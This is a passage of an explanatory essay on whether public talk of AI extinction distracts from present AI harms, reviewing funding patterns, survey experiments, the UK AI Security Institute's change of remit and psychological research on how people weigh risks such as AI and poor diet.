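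*On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), the book chapter version, attributes the conflict mostly to misunderstandings. It favors an alliance of both groups against accelerationists, who think the main danger is that caution will slow AI down. But an alliance would not settle their disagreement about whether the risk of extinction is real. Some ethicists believe it is imaginary, which would make any time spent on it a waste, even if it distracted people from nothing in particular. If the risk is real, some distraction may be justified.

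### Would the money move?

Alexander's strongest point in 2021 was that the money for work on superintelligence came from donors who cared about existential risk in particular. Acemoglu seemed to imagine a general AI fund that could move this money to work on biased algorithms. Alexander expected that if the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, gave up on AI, it would pay for work on nuclear war or pandemics instead. He expected that Elon Musk, too, would spend his money on some other enthusiasm if he gave up on AI.

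This still looks right for the largest private funder, Coefficient Giving. It is expanding its work on both AI safety and biosecurity, so any money it took out of AI safety would probably go to biosecurity. This is an inference from its interests, because its AI safety spending has been rising and there has been no withdrawal to observe.

Alexander's claim applies less well to some of the newer funding. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers young people as well as safety, so its managers could shift money between the two. Governments now provide funding too. In November 2023, Britain set up what GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* calls the first publicly backed AI safety institute. Ministers have to answer for present harms as well as future ones, and they can tell such an institute what to study. They could therefore do what a critic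 asks and spend less public money on remote dangers, which was hardly possible in 2021.

Researchers' time may be harder to redirect than public money. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller describe safety and ethics as two largely parallel tracks. If few people move between them, the fields compete less for staff but also benefit less from each other's findings.

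### Early evidence

The extinction statement and the open letters of spring 2023 provided a rough natural test, because talk of extinction increased suddenly. Häggström cites Erich Grunewald's analysis of what happened to AI ethics over the rest of that year. Google searches for its best-known advocates and organisations mostly held steady or rose, and the advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. Foundations also kept giving. In 2021, the Ford Foundation had granted $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023 it granted the group another $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year.

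These figures make it hard to believe that extinction talk caused an immediate collapse in support for work on present harms, but they don't rule out a smaller loss. ChatGPT had increased interest in AI generally, and attention to present harms might have grown faster without talk of extinction. Grunewald tried to separate the two influences statistically and found that most effects of extinction talk were too small to distinguish from zero, though it seemed to reduce searches about copyright.

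For a four-week project in an AI governance course, Daniel Friedrich ran an experiment on 82 students' attitudes to AI safety and AI ethics. Those who had to think about safety first expressed more support for policies against AI bias, and students who worried more about one subject tended to worry more about the other. Friedrich concluded that the two causes reinforce each other. But the sample was small, and he made six comparisons (three kinds of attitude in each direction), which gives roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

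### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, report a much larger test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, putting their hypotheses and methods on record beforehand.

One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how alarming the prose was.

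In Study 1, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. So in Study 2 they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, in a separate question, how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

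| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing immediate harm too. In Study 3, every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

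The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which is what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of them would be expected to pass the usual test by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value for this result was 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A p-value so close to the limit does not settle the question either way, so it was sensible to ask it again.

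Study 3 found a rise of 0.11 instead of a fall, and the rise could easily be chance. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, so a true fall of 0.42 is unlikely among people like those in Study 3, but a fall of up to about 0.2, roughly 2% of the scale, is possible. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas those in Study 3 rated them all.

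The impact ratings are also odd. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although a catastrophe for the whole species would be worse than a biased hiring program. Perhaps they were also considering how likely each risk was, which Hoes and Gilardi had tried to separate from impact.

### What a survey answer leaves out

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about bias and misinformation. Hoes described the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

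But Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about competition for limited space, which the experiments did not test. The control group read no headlines, so the five articles about extinction did not replace articles about something else. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave another story off it. To see what readers lose as a result, researchers would need to compare the people who read about extinction with those who read about immediate harms, preferably over months.

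Ratings also don't force people to choose between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a minister with room for only one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi's first two studies did include some questions closer to action, such as whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their published test of the distraction hypothesis uses the three ratings. They also finished collecting data in June 2024, more than two years before Coxon's post drew 100 million views, and five headlines in a survey are little exposure compared with that.

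### Worry and attention

Climate researchers have tested a more general form of this idea for years. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one thing makes them worry less about others. Concern about climate change seemed to fall during the 2008 recession, which is some evidence for her proposal. Covid-19 later provided a far more sudden test.

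*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Their views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, about the danger to their own families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid. Yet the share of British tweets about the climate fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first months.

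Weber and others found the same split in a larger study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which followed surveys, news and Twitter in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

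This distinction helps explain why the two sides in the AI debate argue about different things. Hoes and Gilardi measured something close to worry and found that it didn't shrink, while Richards and colleagues wrote about attention, which the pandemic suggests can shrink. The pandemic also weakens Alexander's argument from silence, since one threat did crowd out talk of another even though hardly anyone complained. Still, Covid dominated the news in a way that AI extinction never has. It is also much less closely related to climate change than one risk of AI is to another, and Alexander would expect attention to one subject to help related ones.

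Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. Anxious people may give high answers to both questions, and a single survey can't show what respondents thought before the invasion. But Błaszczyk and Dyczek also cite an experiment in which Europeans who read a message mentioning Covid or Russian aggression supported climate policies less than those who read only about the climate. Policy support is closer than worry to what critics of extinction talk care about, so this is probably the best experimental evidence for their view, although it is not about AI.

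### Laws and institutions

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine whether extinction talk distracts from present harms in politics and business. They break the argument into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for the future. For each, they ask whether it is happening, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms. They find little support for most of these links. For instance, investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so they are not neutral.

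California is the best example for people who doubt that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies. The veto counts against the view that the extinction framing mainly serves the industry. It doesn't show that the framing took no attention from present harms, because legislators had to spend time on the bill before he could veto it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, issued at the height of the first wave of alarm, also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

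Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing racist and abusive material from training data may reduce present harm without helping to keep a superintelligence under control, and a regulator may have to choose between requiring that and requiring measures for control.

Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who co-wrote the reply to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about talk of extinction distracting from present harms. He had come to think that it had distracted neither the public nor the coalitions that lobby for laws, and that safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, even when they were unwilling to cooperate.

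Kayser-Bril offers the European Union as a case on the other side. He writes that before 2023, official documents on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Within months, by his account, she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. The order of events fits his theory, but it fits others equally well. A politician who wanted European companies to catch up with American ones would have had reason to weaken the law anyway, and Kayser-Bril gives no evidence that talk of extinction changed her mind.

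The clearest case of an institution dropping a present harm is in Britain. When Rishi Sunak's government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks (ADS Group, *UK AI Security Institute established*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who objected (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

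The institute concentrated its limited budget on grave dangers and gave up on bias, which looks like what Richards and colleagues predicted, but extinction did not take the place of bias. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Fraud and such images are present harms, and both were on Ball's list of what legislators should deal with instead of extinction.

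The institute kept some interest in the more remote danger. In a statement to Parliament ten days after the change, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them. But other aims seem to have driven the change. Fortune (2025) reports that Kyle spoke of helping to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security. The change removed bias from the institute's remit and the word "safety" from its name, so people worried about bias and people worried about extinction both lost something.

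The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start. If he is right, bias may never have been much of a priority there, whatever Sunak promised. Critics could fairly blame the founders' preoccupation with extreme risks for that. Testing the claim would require comparing the institute's spending and staff time on each subject before and after the change, and a list of its planned research doesn't contain those figures.

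## How do people weigh risks that differ in time, scale and familiarity?

People who disagree about AI risk often attribute each other's views to bias. Critics may say that AI frightens people because it is strange and dramatic, while those who worry may say that most people ignore the risk because nothing like it has happened before. Psychologists have found evidence for both kinds of mistake, and for several others that affect how people compare the risks of superintelligence and an unhealthy diet. Some of these findings have held up much better than others.

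### Risks that people choose

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as those of hunting and skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits, assuming that society had already settled on risks it found acceptable. People mostly choose what they eat, but hardly anyone chose to have companies build superintelligence.

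Later researchers often quoted the ratio without Starr's caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed his data and found little support for it. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and he had placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily because a flood has no benefit to measure. His estimates of benefit also depended heavily on the method he chose. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but another reasonable method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks, the curves crossed, so there was no single ratio between them. They agreed that choice and control affect which risks people accept, but thought any particular number was speculative.

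The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is slightly more than half the average young adult's yearly risk from diet-related heart disease. Someone who accepts twice as much danger from their own meals as from other people's decisions can therefore consistently object more to the AI risk, even on that low estimate. They would be objecting to having no say, though, which is different from thinking the danger is more likely.

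### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed a decade of research on fear of technology in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how many people they could kill at once. The ratings fell into two groups, "dread" for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and "unknown" for those that were new, delayed, hard to observe or poorly understood. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths, but the public's depended much more on dread.

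*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as a typical example of something new that people feel they have little control over. An AI that killed everyone would also be about as catastrophic as anything could be. A poor diet is familiar, feels controllable and kills people one at a time. Slovic's research therefore suggests that people will fear AI more than its probability justifies, and a poor diet less.

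Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the original 1978 study with 75 Americans. The two studies ranked the 30 risks similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, and the ratings still fell into the same two broad groups. But participants gave higher risk scores to better-known dangers, such as handguns and smoking. Dread raised perceived risk about as much as being unknown lowered it. If that holds for AI, people could worry less about it because it is unfamiliar.

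The evidence on newness is less clear, because another of their analyses found that newer technologies seemed riskier once the other qualities were held constant. With only 30 items and nine overlapping ratings, the study can't separate these influences reliably. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) found that the two groups of qualities only partly fitted Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. For two of the four, control and choice formed a third group. Dread is a well-replicated description of how people see hazards, but it can't be used to calculate how much they will fear a new one.

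### Food now, illness later

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) tested it with office workers in Amsterdam, who chose a snack a week in advance and could change their minds when it arrived. About half chose an unhealthy snack in advance, but more than four fifths chose one when they were about to eat it.

In a common model, people multiply the value of everything that isn't immediate by a fraction, β. Suppose a doughnut gives a woman 8 units of pleasure and does 10 units of harm to her health years later, and her β is 0.7. A week ahead, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so they count as 5.6 and 7, and she plans to refuse the doughnut. When it is in front of her, the pleasure counts as 8 and the harm still counts as 7, so she eats it. Next week she will make the same plan and break it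 again. This is one cause of the gap between people's intentions and their behaviour.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) collected 220 estimates of β, which measures present bias, from 28 papers that used one standard method. People were present-biased on average, but results varied widely between studies, and researchers seemed somewhat more likely to report results that showed the bias. Present bias looked stronger for things like work than for money.

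Present bias can also lead people to neglect AI risk. A company that releases a powerful model earns money at once, while any disaster comes later and falls mostly on others. But for a young person who accepts Hubinger's estimate, AI is now a nearer danger than heart disease, contrary to the usual assumption. His estimate of more than 10% covers only the next ten years, whereas a poor diet mostly kills people in old age. If a 23-year-old discounts future harm by 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps 74% of its weight and one fifty years away keeps 23%.

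In 2023, Lazar and colleagues could reasonably assume that most people who signed the extinction statement thought runaway AI was some way off. Many people close to the technology now want action soon. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Forecasts of a catastrophe within a decade may be wrong, but critics have to dispute them rather than dismiss the concern as a preference for distant generations over living people.

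### The number of lives at stake

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to respond about equally to a small problem and a much larger one of the same kind. In the best-known study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people in the early 1990s what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so the average rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

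In many later surveys, people offered to pay more when more was at stake, though often much less than in proportion. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites a similar result for risks to people. Respondents would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, though the first reduction is three times as large. Some may have named a sum that felt right for a safety measure, as the people asked about birds may have named one that felt right for a donation.

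Eight billion deaths won't feel a million times worse than eight thousand, so we should expect people to worry too little about extinction. For the same reason, we should expect them to worry too little about the millions of deaths that researchers attribute to diet each year.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst, but only about a quarter of those given the plain version of the question thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The majority's answer need not reflect scope insensitivity. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only living people should agree with the majority.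 The second step is worse only if the loss of future generations matters a great deal.

### Frightening outcomes and small probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for what happens when strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome is and ignore how likely it is. His main evidence comes from Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10.

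The same paper reported an experiment with 40 participants, in which 70% preferred a kiss from a favourite film star to $50 when the chance of getting either was 1%, and 35% did when it was certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, part of a database of replications, records one attempt to repeat it, which failed. Among more than 7,000 people, 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The attempt didn't cover the paper's findings on electric shocks. Later experiments on shocks and on arsenic in drinking water supported probability neglect. In the arsenic research, people would pay no more to remove a vividly described cancer risk when it was ten times larger. Probability neglect is still plausible, but the failed replication is a good reason not to rely heavily on the 2001 paper.

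People also ignore differences between small probabilities when they aren't frightened. Sunstein describes a study in which people would pay the same amount for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Each person considered only one risk, and few people have a sense of what such a number means on its own. The same researchers found little difference in how people responded to risks of 1 in 650 and 1 in 68,000. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, about 1 in 260, is not far outside that range.

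Many people sort dangers into safe and unsafe. Below some threshold, they treat the risk as zero and pay almost nothing for insurance, and above it they pay far more than their expected loss. In one study, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt if the chance of dying was 1 in 4 million per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. Sunstein thinks an individual can sensibly ignore a very small risk but a government can't, because a 1 in 500,000 risk of death means about 400 deaths in a population of 200 million.

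Someone who has vividly imagined the end of the world may react to a 0.4% risk much as they would to a 10% risk, and reassurance may not help. Sunstein cites research in which discussing an unlikely danger made people more worried, even when most of what they heard was trustworthy assurance that the risk was tiny. Someone who thinks of AI as science fiction may instead treat a 10% risk as zero.

### What comes to mind

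People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the availability heuristic in 1973. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found signs of it when they asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often 41 causes of death occurred. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed roughly 15 times as many.

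News coverage is similarly distorted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares how common 15 causes of death were in the United States in 2023 with how often the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website covered them.

| Cause | Deaths compared with coverage |
|---|---|
| Heart disease and cancer | 56% of the deaths, 7% of the coverage |
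| Homicide and terrorism | Under 1% of the deaths, more than half of the coverage |
| Homicide alone | 43 times its share of deaths (*New York Times*) |
| Terrorism alone | Over 18,000 times its share of deaths (*New York Times*) |

Acisu (2025), in notes on the method published under the same title, reports similar results for more than 200 American news sources. The terrorism figure is the least reliable. Only 16 people died from terrorism in the United States in 2023, but the article count included terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel that year. The neglect of heart disease is much harder to attribute to how articles were counted. Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, which is too routine for editors to report as news every morning.

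The gap may affect what people fear. In a survey the article cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never did. Frightened people may also seek out crime news, so the coverage may not have caused all of the difference.

Comparing coverage with past deaths can't show whether AI extinction gets too much coverage, because it has caused no deaths and any coverage would count as too much. The same would have been true of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Past deaths are a sensible standard for dangers that kill at a steady rate, but a poor one for a disaster that could happen only once.

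Availability can also make AI seem less dangerous than it is. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2005) found that when Germans judged how common various risks were, their judgements fitted the number of cases they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Most adults know someone who has had a heart attack, but no AI takeover has happened for them to recall. People have seen takeovers in films, but this may also make the idea easy to dismiss as fiction.

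In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) think the danger fails to move people because it is so unprecedented. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate the danger to their own lives. Avoiding thoughts of death fits the result less well than the other two explanations, since heart disease campaigns also mention death. Because they want to mobilise the public, they measured what stirs people to act rather than what people believe. The test also took place before Coxon's warning, whose reach suggests that extinction can get people's attention in the right circumstances.

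### When a warning spreads

The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for the process Lichtenberg sees in the response to Coxon, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Their theory applies to true warnings as well as false ones.

Economists have a related model, the information cascade, in which a large crowd can agree based on very little evidence. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be true or false, and each person who looks into it privately reaches the right answer 70% of the time. The first two people both conclude that it is true and say so. A third concludes that it is false but, given the first two conclusions, should still think it 70% likely to be true, and so endorses it too. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a million people may endorse the warning based on two investigations. The chance that it is true is 0.49/(0.49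 + 0.09), or about 84%, however large the crowd becomes.

If the first two people had publicly dismissed the warning, a million others could have dismissed it for equally little reason. Serious politicians avoided the subject of AI extinction for many years, and their silence may have been based on as few investigations as the alarm is now. To learn more from the crowd, a reader has to find the people who investigated for themselves.

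### A former believer

One former believer in AI risk, trained in mathematics and computer science, has written about why they changed their mind. They already had a well-paid, widely admired skill and thought the only thing left to want was "cosmic significance". Working to save the universe from AI would have given them that, so they had a strong motive to find the arguments convincing.

They also blamed language. People talk about a "self-driving" car as though it had intentions, but calling it "pre-driven" makes it clear that engineers chose how it would behave. After translating the arguments for AI risk in this way, they no longer found any of them convincing. They thought that stating probabilities as percentages makes people reluctant to give sufficiently tiny ones, and suggested that the chance of AI safety work being effective might be below 10⁻⁵⁰.

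The confession about motive is the most useful part because others in the field can ask themselves whether they share it. The point about language is weaker, since something described with a euphemism can still be dangerous. Nobody could have evidence good enough to justify a figure of 10⁻⁵⁰, so they may have overcorrected.

People also have motives for believing that AI is safe. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company would like the company to be harmless, and so would anyone who wants to avoid worrying. A motive is a reason to check someone's arguments, but the arguments may still be right.

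Knowing that a bias affects someone's estimate of a risk doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because other biases may push it the other way. Suppose someone would put the risk from AI at 5% if nothing distorted their judgement. Dread triples their estimate, and the lack of any precedent cuts it to a fifth, so they end up at 3%. A critic who knows only about dread will tell them to lower their estimate, when they should raise it. Nobody has measured how strongly each bias affects beliefs about AI, and without an independent estimate of the risk, based on what AI is likely to do, nobody can tell which way a particular person is wrong.

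### The ethics of discounting the future

Some of these patterns are mistakes even by the person's own standards. The woman who eats the doughnut didn't do what she planned, and hardly anyone would say on reflection that the other 198,000 birds were worth only $8. Other patterns may reflect what people care about. Someone who would pay more to avoid a terrifying death than a peaceful one hasn't miscalculated, because terror is bad in itself. Philosophers disagree about three such preferences that affect the comparison between AI and diet.

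Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit merely because it comes later. Expecting people to be richer later and fearing that the benefit may never arrive are separate reasons for discounting. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on weak imagination. Derek Parfit gave the standard illustration that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Yet a death doesn't seem to matter less to the person who dies because it happens later.

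The economist Kenneth Arrow defended some discounting. If every future generation counted equally, and saving now could benefit all of them, people alive today might have to give up an enormous share of their income. Arrow thought that people can't be morally required to sacrifice so much and may give their own generation some priority. His critics can answer that limiting the required sacrifice would solve this problem without making later lives count for less.

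The dispute over discounting matters greatly to anyone whose argument rests on the distant future. A discount rate of 1% a year reduces the weight of a life 500 years from now to less than 1%. But a life lost ten years from now still has about 91% of its weight, so the same rate hardly affects the case for preventing a catastrophe within a decade.

Philosophers also disagree about how much people should care about their own future. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher, held that a rational person cares equally about every part of their life. Parfit replied that a man of 23 may share few memories, aims or character traits with himself at 75, and might reasonably care less about him. In terms of self-interest, this would partly excuse a bad diet. But Parfit added that if the old man is almost like another person, ruining his health may be morally wrong.

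### Family, strangers and victims with names

People also disagree about whether it is right to favour oneself and one's family. William Godwin argued in 1793 that if a fire trapped the great writer Archbishop Fénelon and his chambermaid, a rescuer should save Fénelon because he would do more good, even if the chambermaid was the rescuer's mother. Most people find this repellent. Bernard Williams said that a man who can save either his wife or a stranger has "one thought too many" if he stops to check whether morality permits him to choose his wife. On this view, love and loyalty help make life worth living, and a morality that constantly overrode them would leave people with little to live for. Philosophers who defend impartiality, such as Peter Singer, answer that a stranger's suffering is just as bad. They add that even an impartial person can accept some partiality, because families usually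 do well when people look after their own.

Parents who put their own children first still have as much reason to fear AI extinction as anyone else, because their children would die too. Their partiality has more effect on how they spend an evening, since cooking vegetables reliably helps their children a little, while campaigning benefits almost entirely other people.

The third preference is for helping identifiable victims. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money for one little girl's operation but barely notice when a cut in hospital funding causes the deaths of patients nobody can name. In an experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), people who had just earned $5 gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000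 people and found no such difference, so the effect may be much weaker than is commonly believed.

Whether people should have this preference is a separate question. Its defenders can say that the girl, like the doctor's heart attack patient, has a stronger claim than anyone who faces only a tiny risk. Its opponents reply that deaths are no less bad when we don't know the victims' names beforehand.

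The distinction between identified and statistical victims doesn't fit extinction neatly. Researchers can be sure that heart disease will kill millions of people next year, but they can't say which people. Extinction would kill everyone, so the only doubt is whether it will happen.
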